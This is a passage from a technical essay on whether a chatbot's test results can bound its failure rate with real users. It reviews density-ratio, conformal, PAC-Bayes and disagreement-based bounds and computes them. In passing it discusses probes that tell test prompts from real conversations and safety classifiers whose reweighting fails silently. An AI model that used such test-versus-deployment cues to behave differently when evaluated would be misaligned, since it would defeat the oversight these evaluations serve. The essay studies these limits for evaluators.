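The remedy that Rhodes and colleagues propose is to insert intermediate distributions between the two and estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbors. Write $p_0$ for the first distribution and $p_m$ for the last. Then

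$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}.$$

Each neighboring pair of distributions should be hard to tell apart, so that a classifier can estimate their density ratio well. On the toy problem, three intermediate distributions gave an almost exact answer from the same 10,000 samples. The method also estimated divergences of more than 30 nats in harder problems.

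The intermediate distributions need samples, which are hard to make for text. For continuous data, Rhodes and colleagues take a weighted sum of one example from each side, but a question about French verbs and a request for Python code have no weighted sum. For discrete data, they join the first part of an example from one side to the last part of an example from the other. Applied to prompts, this produces texts that switch from French verbs to Python in the middle of a sentence. Neighboring distributions then differ in where the switch occurs, which a good classifier can detect. The classifier could therefore still separate each neighboring pair almost perfectly, which is the problem the intermediate distributions were meant to avoid.

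The chain can also fail on simple numerical data, because each classifier trains on two neighboring distributions but the product needs all of them to be accurate on the same input. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch and found no harm from it in their experiments. Srivastava, Han, Rhodes and colleagues (*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, 2023) did find harm. They placed three intermediate distributions between two narrow normal distributions centered on −1 and 1. All four classifiers were accurate on samples like those they had trained on, but the shift to samples from the two original distributions made them and their product inaccurate.

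They instead train one classifier to distinguish the two original distributions and at least one auxiliary distribution that overlaps both. The log density ratio of any two distributions is the difference between the classifier's scores for them. In the example with narrow peaks, one wide auxiliary distribution covering both was enough.

When texts are long, an auxiliary distribution broad enough to cover both test prompts and users' prompts tends to give too little probability to either kind. For example, if the auxiliary texts came from a general language model that differed from users' prompts by 0.1 nats per token, the difference would reach 20 nats after 200 tokens, and the chasm would reappear. A random mixture of test prompts and users' prompts would overlap both, but it would add little information because the operator already has prompts of both kinds.

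### Ratios without an upper limit

Mixtures of whole prompts do have a use in the theory. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove convergence for ratios that have no maximum, whereas much earlier theory assumed that the ratio was bounded or already known. They first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target:

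$$\phi(x) = \frac{T(x)}{(1-\alpha)S(x)+\alpha T(x)} \le \frac1\alpha.$$

They then cap the estimate slightly below its maximum and convert it back with $w = (1-\alpha)\phi/(1-\alpha\phi)$.

The relative ratio $\phi$ is easier to estimate than $w$ because it is bounded and usually smoother, but converting it back to $w$ can greatly magnify small errors. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, a relative ratio of 1.98 corresponds to $w = 99$, and 1.99 corresponds to $w = 199$. At this $\alpha$, $\phi$ is twice the probability $p(x)$ from the classifier formula, so the same problem occurs when the classifier is nearly certain.

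The guarantee has two main assumptions. The relative ratio must be smooth, to a degree measured by a number $\iota \ge \tfrac12$, and the average of $w^m$ over the source must be finite for some $m$ above 2. With $n$ unlabeled prompts from each side, the error limit shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-\frac{\iota}{2\iota+1}\left(1-\frac4m\right)}.$$

The theorem allows any $m$ above 2, but the limit shrinks only if $m$ is above 4. When every such average is finite, the exponent can come close to −¼ for the least smooth ratios allowed and −½ for the smoothest. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as much data in the first case and 100 times as much in the second.

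When text has limited length and the two distributions overlap fully, all these averages are finite. They can still be enormous, and the square root of the average of $w^m$ multiplies the error limit. In the two-word language from the discussion of thin overlap, the most favorable whole number for $m$ is 6 for sequences of 1,000 tokens, which gives a multiplier of about $4 \times 10^{30}$. Even for the smoothest ratio, the guaranteed error would fall below 1 only after more than $10^{180}$ prompts.

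Liu and colleagues also work out how much unlabeled data a learner needs when it trains on weighted examples. For the learner to learn about as fast as it would with known ratios, at every level of smoothness they consider, the number of unlabeled examples must grow as the number of labeled ones raised to the power $1+1/(2\iota)$. At the lowest smoothness the power is 2, so 10,000 labeled examples would need 100 million unlabeled ones from each distribution, ignoring constants. They regard this as reasonable for text, which is plentiful on the web in unlabeled form. However, users' prompts to one chatbot are much scarcer.

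### Weighting in an embedding space

A common way to avoid these numbers is to estimate the density ratio of the texts' embeddings instead of the texts themselves. If many texts share an embedding, its ratio is the average of their ratios under the source distribution, so the weights vary less. For example, if a date in the system prompt separates every test from every real conversation, it doesn't affect the ratio as long as the embedding ignores dates.

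*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this idea for classifiers. The method learns a compact representation from labeled source data, estimates the ratio between the two domains within it, and trains a weighted predictor. The part of the error bound due to estimating the ratio shrinks as $m^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $m$ is now the number of examples used to estimate it, $\beta$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $\beta = 2$ and 10 dimensions, making that part ten times smaller takes $10^7$ times as much data. With 384 dimensions, the size of a small sentence embedding, it takes $10^{194}$ times as much. The method still had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets, so it can perform much better in practice than the bound guarantees.

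These rates hold only if the representation is sufficient, meaning that the full input adds no information about the outcome once the representation is known. For the chatbot, this is the earlier assumption that the failure rate depends only on a summary of the text. If this is false, the error bound of Jiao and colleagues gains terms for the lost information and for differences between the two domains in how the outcome depends on the representation. The representation is also learned from source labels, so a feature of users' prompts that matters only in combinations missing from the test can look irrelevant during learning.

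### Conformal prediction with estimated weights

One application to language models uses conformal prediction, which aims for a different kind of guarantee. It turns a model's single answer into a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

For a multiple-choice question, the score of an answer can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives it. The method computes the score of the correct answer to each of, for example, 99 calibration questions and uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new question, the prediction set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. If the new question comes from the same distribution as the calibration questions, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set contains the correct answer at least 90%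 of the time.

This holds for any model, however poor. A poor model gets large sets, and a set of all possible answers always contains the right one. The 90% is an average over questions and calibration samples, so the method could succeed on all easy questions and fail on many hard ones.

The ranking argument fails under covariate shift. Tibshirani and co-authors repaired it in 2019 by weighting each calibration score by its question's density ratio. The new question's score is unknown, so its weight is placed on a score of infinity. If that weight exceeds 10% of the total, including itself, the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every answer. With 1,000 calibration questions whose weights add up to 1,000, this happens to any question with a ratio above 111. For long texts, calibration weights are mostly near zero and a new question's ratio can be enormous, so the guarantee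 would be valid but useless because almost every set would contain every answer.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) change two parts of this method in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They estimate the density ratios from embeddings of the questions, using a classifier trained on calibration questions and unlabeled target questions. They also replace the new question's ratio with a fixed number $\lambda$, by default the largest weight among the calibration questions, so all target questions share one threshold.

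The share of the total weight on infinity is now between $1/(n_{\text{eff}}+1)$ and $1/(\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1)$, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size computed from the estimated weights. For a 90% target, the sets therefore contain every answer if $n_{\text{eff}}$ is below 9, and the threshold is finite if $n_{\text{eff}}$ is above 81.

With the default $\lambda$, the method does not become more cautious when all the calibration weights are low, although Lin and colleagues write that it does and take such weights as a sign of a large shift. If every weight is 0.001, then $\lambda$ is 0.001 too, the common factor cancels, and the result is ordinary conformal prediction with no correction. The 2019 method would have returned every answer in that situation.

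The coverage theorem shows what the change costs. Let $\mathbf v$ be the list of calibration scores with the new question's score at the end, and let $\mathbf v^{(i)}$ be the same list after the new score trades places with the $i$-th. If $\lambda$ is at least the largest weight, then

$$P(\text{set contains the correct answer}) \ge 0.9 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_i\,\mathrm{TV}(\mathbf v^{(i)}, \mathbf v)\big],$$

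where $\pi_i$ is the $i$-th question's share of the total weight and the total variation distance (TV) is taken with the weights known. Without a shift, and with equal weights, trading places changes nothing and the sum is zero. With a shift, the sum could be 0.05 or 0.5. Measuring it takes the scores of correct answers in the target domain, which are exactly what the method is meant to do without.

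The paper simplifies the sum by comparing questions one pair at a time. If scores are independent given the embeddings, the sum is at most twice the average distance between the score distributions of a calibration question and the new one, given their embeddings. A multiple-choice question has one correct answer, and the model gives it one probability, so its score is a fixed number. If no two questions share an embedding, the distance between two questions' score distributions is therefore 1 whenever their scores differ. The bound on the sum is then about 2, and the guaranteed coverage is about 0.9 − 2, which is negative, so the simplified bound is vacuous even without shift. A final step, which assumes that score distributions change gradually across the embedding space, fails for the same reason.

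The experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. Lin and colleagues used a version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with 17 subjects and six possible answers per question. They tested 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs, with a target of 90% coverage. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well below the target on some pairs, and for several models on more than half. The new method raised median coverage for all 16 models and left fewer pairs far below the target, while making the prediction sets only modestly larger.

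Coverage rose most where it had been lowest. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the method responds to the shift and doesn't just enlarge every set. That is plausible, but uniform enlargement could produce some of the same pattern, since a pair that starts at 70% has more room to rise than one at 92%. Some pairs also remained below 90%, as the theorem allows. The results support the method as a correction for multiple-choice tests, but they don't guarantee a minimum coverage for a new subject, let alone limit how often a chatbot's single free-form answer is harmful.

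### What an embedding leaves out

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael calculate how wrong an estimate can be when it relies on an embedding. Their calculation covers the outside variables mentioned earlier and any information in the text that the embedding did not keep.

The method starts from a doubly robust estimate, which combines density ratios with a second model that predicts the loss on each input. Given complete information, the estimate is correct if either the ratios or the predictions are correct, but both can be wrong in the same direction when only an embedding is available.

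Suppose an embedding separates everyday questions from other prompts but maps programming and role-play to the same place. Together, programming and role-play make up 20% of test prompts and 40% of user prompts, so their combined density ratio is 2, and they fail 0.5% of the time in the test. The operator estimates a failure rate of 0.2% among users, whether using the ratio or the predicted loss. The true rate is 1%, because all the failures are in role-play, and its share of prompts has grown tenfold. The operator cannot detect that growth because the embedding doesn't separate role-play from programming.

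The size of this error is at most

$$|\text{estimate} - \text{truth}| \le |\rho|\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

| Factor | What it measures | Value here | Known without users' failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | Typical error when predicting failures from the embedding | 0.032 | Yes |
| $\nu$ | Square root of the average squared weight, using the embedding | 1.12 | Yes |
| $C_Y$ | How much of that prediction error the omitted information would remove | 0.31 | No |
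| $C_D$ | How much the omitted information would add to the average squared weight | 0.73 | No |
| $\rho$ | Correlation between what the embedding misses about failures and what it misses about the shift | 1 | No |

Multiplying the five gives 0.8 percentage points, which is exactly the error. (The paper defines $\rho$ as a squared correlation, but the bound needs the correlation itself.)

The operator can calculate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from test results and unlabeled prompts, but has to assume values for the sensitivity parameters $C_Y$, $C_D$ and $\rho$. $C_Y$ and $|\rho|$ cannot exceed 1, but $C_D$ has no maximum. $C_D$ compares the weights for embeddings with the weights for the full information, which can vary enormously for long texts. An embedding can make $\nu$ small by moving this variation into $C_D$, which the operator can't measure.

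Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael suggest choosing plausible values by dropping known features from the representation and measuring the effect. This gives a sense of scale under the further assumption that the unknown omissions are about as important as the dropped features.

They tested the framework on GPT-4.1 with MATH, a set of competition problems that the model had probably seen in training, and two sets of altered versions. One set changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the reasoning a problem requires. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both sets, and more so for the second. The bound reached the true performance once they assumed strong enough omitted variables, but they needed the results on the altered problems to choose that strength.

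The overlap measurements are more troubling, because most of the text representations they tried gave a $\nu^2$ close to 1 for the problems with altered reasoning, as if nothing had shifted. One of these was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedding model that the conformal method used in its main MMLU experiments. Using GPT-4.1 itself as the representation gave a much larger value. One word-list method gave a negative estimate, which is impossible for an average of squares, and they took this as a sign that overlap had failed badly.

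In other experiments, they trained models to minimize the bound. The value of $\rho C_Y C_D$ that worked best was about 0.8 for rating the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech. With the same test results, the upper limit on the users' failure rate would be 3.0% if the chatbot's operator borrowed the larger value. With the smaller value it would be 0.4%, which is below the true rate of 1%.

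### Reweighting tests on text classifiers

Two studies from 2026 tried reweighting on classifiers of the kind companies place around language models. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that act only when confident and otherwise pass the case on. One of its tests uses CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, some of which the assistant cannot handle. The target was for the system to be correct on at least 90% of the requests it acted on.

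When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, a system calibrated on the original mix of requests was right only 75.3% of the time. Reweighting with the exact proportions raised this to 93.5%, but the system then acted on just 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it acted on more requests but was right less often than with the exact ones.

They also changed the outcomes while keeping the distribution of inputs the same. Every ratio of input densities is then 1 and a classifier has nothing to separate, so the ratios contain "no corrective signal". When this shift affected 5% of cases, recalibrating with fresh labels brought accuracy back to 91.3% but cut coverage roughly in half. At 10%, the recalibrated system stopped acting altogether. Monitoring detected a 2.5% shift of this type within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

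The chatbot's operator has the same problem if the log omits a system prompt that has changed, or if an embedding drops the relevant part of the context.

Certifying each kind of prompt separately would avoid needing ratios between kinds, because the failure rate within role-play does not depend on how common role-play is. Priye and colleagues calculate how many examples this requires. For an 80% chance of certifying at least 90% accuracy when the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 examples, and 50 groups need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the 10% limit, 50 groups need 13,407 each. Within each group, the test prompts must still be like those in use.

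*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studies four classifiers that flag harmful prompts, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. When an alarm detected a shift, the system estimated density ratios from the classifiers' embeddings by logistic regression and used them to reweight its conformal sets. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old and new prompts perfectly, and every weight fell to the minimum the software allowed. Because the weights were all equal, the reweighting had no effect, and the system gave no error message.

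The experiment made separation easy because the reference prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, a distinction safety classifiers are built to make. But logistic regression should fail in the same way whenever two samples are far apart in many dimensions. An operator could easily miss this failure, because the weights would also be equal if there had been no shift. The classifier's accuracy on fresh prompts distinguishes the two cases, since it is about 50% when nothing has changed and close to 100% when the weights have collapsed.

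Leong reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On prompts from a later period, this raised the share of conformal sets containing the correct label by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat the measurement for the other four types of shift and presents the method as a heuristic without a guarantee. Reducing the dimensions restores overlap by discarding differences between old and new prompts, and checking whether the classifier's mistakes depend on those differences requires labeled prompts.

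## What the bounds come to when they are computed

Papers that prove these bounds seldom compute them. Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 published bounds for a learner with labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and found no paper that had computed its whole bound. Some had computed individual terms, generally for models simpler than neural networks. So Breitholtz and Johansson did the calculation themselves for image classifiers, under conditions that favored the bounds.

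### Three bounds out of 25

One study examined 25 bounds, looking for any that a practitioner could estimate from the available data, compute for a neural network, and expect to be reasonably close to the true error. Twenty-two cannot be estimated because, even with covariate shift and overlap, they contain a term that depends on target labels, usually the joint error λ or a closely related term. Sixteen of the 25 are also intractable for neural networks, in most cases because they require a maximum over every classifier the network could represent.

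Three bounds remained. One, from 2012, uses distances of the same family as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Another is the importance-weighting bound of Cortes and colleagues. The third, published by Germain and co-authors in 2016, multiplies source errors by the largest density ratio. The first two control sampling error with measures of the hypothesis class that nobody can compute for a neural network, and replacing those measures with the VC dimension gives uninformative values. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore rebuilt both with PAC-Bayes analysis, which the Germain bound already used.

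### Paying for how far training moved

The VC-dimension allowance depends on every classifier that training could have produced. A PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far training moved the classifier that it did produce. Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses a probability distribution over networks, the prior π. After training, the analyst chooses a second distribution, the posterior ρ, which is usually a bell-shaped cloud around the trained weights. The bound limits the average risk of a network drawn at random from ρ. Without any shift, one version is

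$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}R(h) \le \frac1\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\hat R(h) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)m},$$

where $\hat R$ is the measured error on $m$ examples, $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. To handle covariate shift, multiply each loss by its density ratio and multiply the last term by the largest ratio, since a weighted loss can be that large.

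Suppose $\gamma$ is ½, there are 50,000 examples and the confidence is 95%. If the KL divergence between posterior and prior is 50,000 nats, the last term is 2, or 200 percentage points, and the bound is vacuous before any weighting. If the divergence is 500 nats, the last term is 2 percentage points. If the largest weight is 11, those 2 points become 22. Devbunova's probe classified every chat message as real use but only 1.5% of benchmark questions, so the largest weight between those two sets is at least 67. A weight of 67 would make the last term 134 points.

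For the chatbot's operator, the KL divergence is zero, because the model was finished before the test and the prior and the posterior can both put all their probability on it. With the exact weights from the three-prompt example, the bound is $2 \times 1\% + 2 \times 10 \times 3.0/10{,}000 = 2.6\%$. This is lower than the 4.6% from Bernstein's inequality because this form of the bound is tighter when failures are rare, but it depends just as heavily on knowing the weights.

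### Two tasks built to be easy

Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by design. In one, a classifier has to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, a version with the digits blended into patches of photographs. Among the zeros, 11/12 of the source images come from MNIST and 1/12 from MNIST-M. The share from MNIST-M rises by 1/12 with each digit, and the target gets the remaining images. Zeros on photographic backgrounds are therefore 11 times as common in the target as in the source, which makes 11 the largest weight.

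The other task is to decide whether a chest X-ray shows no abnormal finding, using images from two collections, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. The source is the 246,072 images that make up CheXpert and 20% of ChestX-ray14. The target is the remaining 89,696 images of ChestX-ray14. The largest weight is again about 11.

The construction of the X-ray task makes it even easier than that number suggests. No CheXpert image can occur in the target, so each has a weight of zero, while each of the 22,424 source images from ChestX-ray14 has a weight of about 11. Importance weighting therefore discards nine-tenths of the source, and what remains is a labeled random sample from the target distribution. An operator in the same position would already have thousands of judged conversations with real users, mixed in with the test prompts.

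### Vacuous at first, then informative

The experiments used three networks of different sizes, including ResNet50, a common image classifier. With a prior that used no data, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks. The fourth, an older bound by Germain and co-authors, was included for comparison although one of its terms requires target labels, which Breitholtz and Johansson supplied for the analysis.

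The problem was the distance between prior and posterior, because a few passes through the data carry a network's weights far from any starting point chosen without using the data. They adopted a remedy that others had developed for learning without shift, which is to let part of the data choose the prior. They trained each network for one pass on a fraction of the source data and centered the prior on the result. They then continued training for five passes on all the source data, centered the posterior there, and computed the bound on the examples not used to choose the prior. The bound stays valid because the prior is independent of those examples.

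With these priors, some of the bounds became informative.

| Bound | How it accounts for shift | What makes it large | Needs target labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (Germain and co-authors, 2013) | Adds the change in how often two random networks disagree | The unobservable term, once the KL divergence is small | Yes |
| Importance weighting | Weights each error by its density ratio | The KL divergence times the largest weight | No |
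| Multiplicative (Germain and co-authors, 2016) | Multiplies all shared source errors by the largest weight | The largest weight, applied to both the errors and the KL divergence | No |
| MMD | Adds a distance between source and target images | The distance itself, which training cannot reduce | No |

The additive bound was the tightest overall, but computing it requires target labels. Importance weighting was close behind and was the tightest bound that doesn't require them. The multiplicative bound was looser because it treats every source error as if it were 11 times as common in the target, even errors on images that are rarer there. The MMD bound doesn't require overlap, but it assumes that the classifier's loss is smooth in a particular sense. No test can check this assumption without overlap, and Breitholtz and Johansson compare it to assuming a small joint error.

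Even the informative bounds were of limited use during training. A bound was generally not at its lowest when target performance was best, because the KL term keeps growing as training continues. The bounds tended to be lower for architectures that performed better, though the paper describes this evidence as inconclusive.

All of these values are computed with exact density ratios, which is legitimate for the two tasks because whoever mixes the datasets knows the proportions. Breitholtz and Johansson warn that estimating the ratios may be infeasible in high dimensions and that a small error in the weights could change the bound considerably. Their result is therefore a best case, with small images, two classes, guaranteed overlap, a largest weight of 11 and no estimation error.

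### When the weights have to be learned

In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, Enabe and Provasi (2026) removed the last of those advantages. They trained a network to estimate the density ratio and used its output in an importance-weighted PAC-Bayes bound. The data were tables of numbers and categories: records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, split by date, and US census records for predicting income, split into five pairs of states. They set their criteria for success before running the experiments.

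The bounds were informative, with a median of 29.8% across the six splits, but they often failed to hold. At 95% nominal confidence, the bound should have held in nearly all ten repetitions on each split.

| Source and target | Change in the share of positive labels | How often the bound held |
|---|---|---|
| New York to Vermont, Texas to Wyoming, California to New York | about none | 100% |
| Florida to Alaska | 6 points | 40% |
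| California to South Dakota | 14 points | 30% |
| Bank calls, earlier to later | 42 points | 0% |

Enabe and Provasi conclude that covariate shift failed on the last three splits and that the bound itself is sound. They may well be right about the bank, where the share of customers who signed up rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. But a change in the share of positive labels does not by itself violate covariate shift. For example, the chatbot's failure rate rises tenfold between test and use with no change in how it responds to any prompt. Errors in the learned weights could also produce the same pattern, and so could the experiment's cap of 5 on each weight, because the bound limits only the risk computed with the learned, capped weights.

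A controlled experiment in the same paper shows that weight errors are a serious possibility. It used two overlapping normal distributions, for which the correct ratio is known. An unconstrained network matched every average the researchers checked, but its ratios at individual points missed the preset accuracy target by a wide margin. For larger shifts, the learned weights varied too little, with an average squared weight 26% to 87% below the correct value. The network was underestimating the largest weights, which makes a bound too low if the failures are concentrated where the weights are largest, as in the chatbot's role-play prompts.

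### Bounding the error with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg avoid density ratios altogether by training the critic described earlier, which agrees with the classifier on source data and disagrees with it on unlabeled target data. Their theorem in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* adds an allowance for sampling. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

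$$R_T(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,\text{critic}) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}.$$

With 10,000 examples from each distribution and 99% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is 3.4 percentage points. It contains no VC dimension or KL divergence, because the classifier and the critic are both fixed before the held-out evaluation. The theorem assumes that the classifier's discrepancy with the correct labels is no larger than its discrepancy with the critic.

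The critics were linear classifiers. Some took the network's internal features as input, and others took only its logits, the class scores that determine its prediction. Rosenfeld and Garg tested both kinds on 11 image datasets, covering everyday objects, satellite photographs and medical images, with several training methods.

| Method | Bound or estimate held, ordinary training | Average distance from true accuracy, ordinary training | Held, domain-adversarial training |
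|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% | 28 points | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 15 points | 75% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling allowance | 75.6% | 9 points | 43.3% |
| Four earlier estimators | 10% to 29% | 7 to 11 points | 2% to 17% |

The earlier estimators predict accuracy from quantities such as the classifier's average confidence. They estimate the true value rather than a safe limit, so frequent overestimates are expected. More worryingly, their overestimates grew as the true accuracy fell. The critic's bound remained informative even on shifts that cut accuracy by up to 70%.

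Nearly all the bound's failures came from domain-adversarial training, which teaches a network to represent source and target examples alike. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this. A critic with a large discrepancy disagrees with the classifier much more often on target examples than on source examples, so its disagreements can be used to detect the target domain. Training that removes the differences needed for detection therefore weakens every critic. It leaves the correct labels unchanged, so the bound's condition becomes less likely to hold.

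Researchers who have target labels can check the condition afterward. Rosenfeld and Garg proved with high confidence that it held for more than half the datasets, and they never found proof that it failed. The argument that nobody chooses the correct labels to maximize the discrepancy is convincing for satellite photographs. It is weaker when people search for inputs that a model gets wrong, as users do when they try to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

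### Critics for text

That study used only image datasets. For a text classifier that flags harmful prompts, the natural critic would be a linear classifier on a language model's activations, and the same separation between domains that makes divergences large would affect this method too. Suppose the text classifier labels nearly every benchmark question and chat message harmless. A critic that labels a prompt harmful whenever Devbunova's probe detects real use would agree with it on 98.5% of benchmark questions and almost no chat messages, giving a discrepancy of about 0.985. Hardly any labeling could have a larger discrepancy, so the condition is safe to assume, but the bound allows an error rate of more than 98%. Features fine-tuned on the source images presumably separated the domains less cleanly, or the image bounds would have been vacuous too.

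One way to lower the bound is to give the critic less information. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this by keeping only the directions in which the features vary most. The bound fell as they removed directions, but it eventually became false. They found that how quickly the critic's predictions come to match the classifier's on the source gives a partial warning, though this speed is only roughly related to how tight the bound is.

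Disagreement is not a useful measure for open-ended answers, because two good replies to the same prompt almost never match word for word. Two chatbots would disagree on nearly every prompt, both in the test and in use, so the difference between the two disagreement rates would be close to zero however badly either chatbot behaved.

The method can still apply to the judge's verdicts. Let $h$ be the constant prediction "no failure", and let the correct label of a prompt be whether the chatbot fails on it, assuming for simplicity that it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The source error of $h$ is then the measured failure rate, and its target error is the failure rate among users. A critic is any function that flags many users' prompts and few test prompts, and its discrepancy is the difference between those two shares. This is the earlier bound for a fixed model and a fixed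 judge, which requires choosing a class of functions $F$. The condition on $F$ is slightly weaker here, since $F$ need not contain the chatbot's failures, only some function whose frequency rises at least as much from test prompts to users' prompts. But a critic as good at recognizing real transcripts as the best detector of Li and colleagues would raise the limit to at least 53%.

### Guarantees for systems that may refuse

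The bounds so far cover all inputs. Other work lets the classifier decline to answer on some inputs, which makes guarantees possible even when the target distribution is arbitrary. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) counts an error only when the classifier answers and is wrong.

Their algorithm also relies on critics. It first trains a classifier $h$ on the labeled source examples. It then searches the class for a critic, another classifier that agrees with $h$ on every source example but disagrees with it on many unlabeled target examples. The system refuses to answer wherever the two disagree. The search repeats until no remaining critic disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share of the target examples. If the correct rule belongs to the class, it is itself a possible critic, so $h$ cannot be wrong on a large share of the inputs that remain.

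For a class of VC dimension $d$, with $n$ labeled source examples and $n$ unlabeled target examples, the system wrongly answers at most $2\varepsilon$ of target inputs and refuses at most $\varepsilon$ of source inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For cutoff classifiers and 10,000 examples of each kind, this limits target errors to 19% and source refusals to 9%. A linear classifier with a VC dimension of 1,601, like the one for product reviews, would need about 730,000 labeled examples before the limit on errors fell below 100%, and the billion-parameter network considered earlier would need roughly 440 trillion. A better algorithm could not reduce these numbers much, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the sum of errors and refusals must be at least on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

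The theorem limits refusals only on the source because no useful limit is possible on an arbitrary target. The refusal rate on the target is at most the source rate plus the total variation distance (TV), so the problem now affects refusals instead of errors. Known density ratios tighten this limit somewhat. If the chatbot's system refused 1% of test prompts, the TV bound would allow it to refuse up to 21% of users' prompts, while a bound using the largest density ratio, 10, would allow up to 10%.

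In the example of even and odd numbers, the system refuses more inputs as the class grows. With cutoff classifiers, a critic that agrees with $h$ on every even number can disagree on at most one odd number, so the system answers nearly everything. If the class also contains classifiers that treat odd numbers differently, one of them agrees with $h$ on every even number and disagrees on every odd one, so the system refuses every target input. A class as rich as a large language model would similarly contain critics that disagree only on recognizably real conversations, and the safe response would be to answer none of them.

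The guarantee also requires a learner that always finds the classifier with the fewest errors, and a class that contains a rule correct in both domains. If the best rule in the class errs with probability $\eta$ in both domains, no method can guarantee a total of errors and refusals below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. When $\eta$ is 1%, this lower limit is something like 10%. A follow-up, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), presents a method that chooses refusals to minimize the worst-case loss directly, and shows how to do so efficiently for cases such as linear regression.

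### Testing for shift before answering at all

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the algorithm reject a whole target distribution instead of single inputs. The algorithm receives labeled source examples and unlabeled target examples, and either rejects or returns a classifier. If it returns a classifier, the target error must be small with high probability, whatever the target distribution is. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm must almost always return a classifier, which rules out an algorithm that always rejects.

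One of their methods compares the moments of the source and target, which are averages of products of input coordinates. If all the moments up to some degree match closely, any two low-degree polynomials differ by about as much on the target as on the source. The algorithm fits a polynomial to the source labels. If polynomials can approximate every rule in the class closely enough from above and below, the fitted polynomial's low error carries over to the target. This avoids computing a discrepancy distance, which takes exponential time with every known algorithm, even for simple classes.

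The results cover halfspaces (rules that classify an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on), intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and small logical formulas. They assume nothing about the target inputs, but in most cases the source inputs must follow a normal distribution or consist of independent fair coin flips. When no rule in the class is perfect, the error limit includes a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this. For halfspaces in $d$ dimensions with imperfect labels, the running time grows roughly as $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted extra error. With 384 dimensions, the size of a small sentence embedding, and an extra error of 10%, that is about $10^{258}$ steps, ignoring constants. Klivans and colleagues also prove that for some classes, including convex sets, the running time must grow exponentially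 with the dimension, making learning much slower than it is without shift.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial, so the method is feasible at least in principle. For deeper networks with general activation functions it grows roughly as

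$$2^{\,k\sqrt{k}\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon},$$

where $k$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer and $t$ is the depth. A toy network with 10 units in that layer, a depth of 3 and an extra error of 0.1 gives an exponent of about 1,265, which means more than $10^{380}$ steps. The bound on the error still contains λ.

These algorithms also produce their own predictor, so they cannot certify a model that a company has already trained. The definition does not require them to accept unless the two input distributions are identical. A chatbot's test prompts and its users' prompts never have identical distributions, so an algorithm could reject every real deployment and still satisfy the definition.

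### The bounds as guides

*Adaptation under Distributional Shifts in Centralized and Federated settings* (Breitholtz, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the audit, says that the theory often relies on implausible assumptions or on quantities that nobody can determine from the observed data. Defenders of the theory can accept this and reply that its main use is to identify what can go wrong, rather than to provide a guarantee. The bounds include three such problems: errors on the source domain, differences between the source and target inputs, and the lack of a single rule that works in both domains. A researcher can try to reduce each of these without knowing their total.

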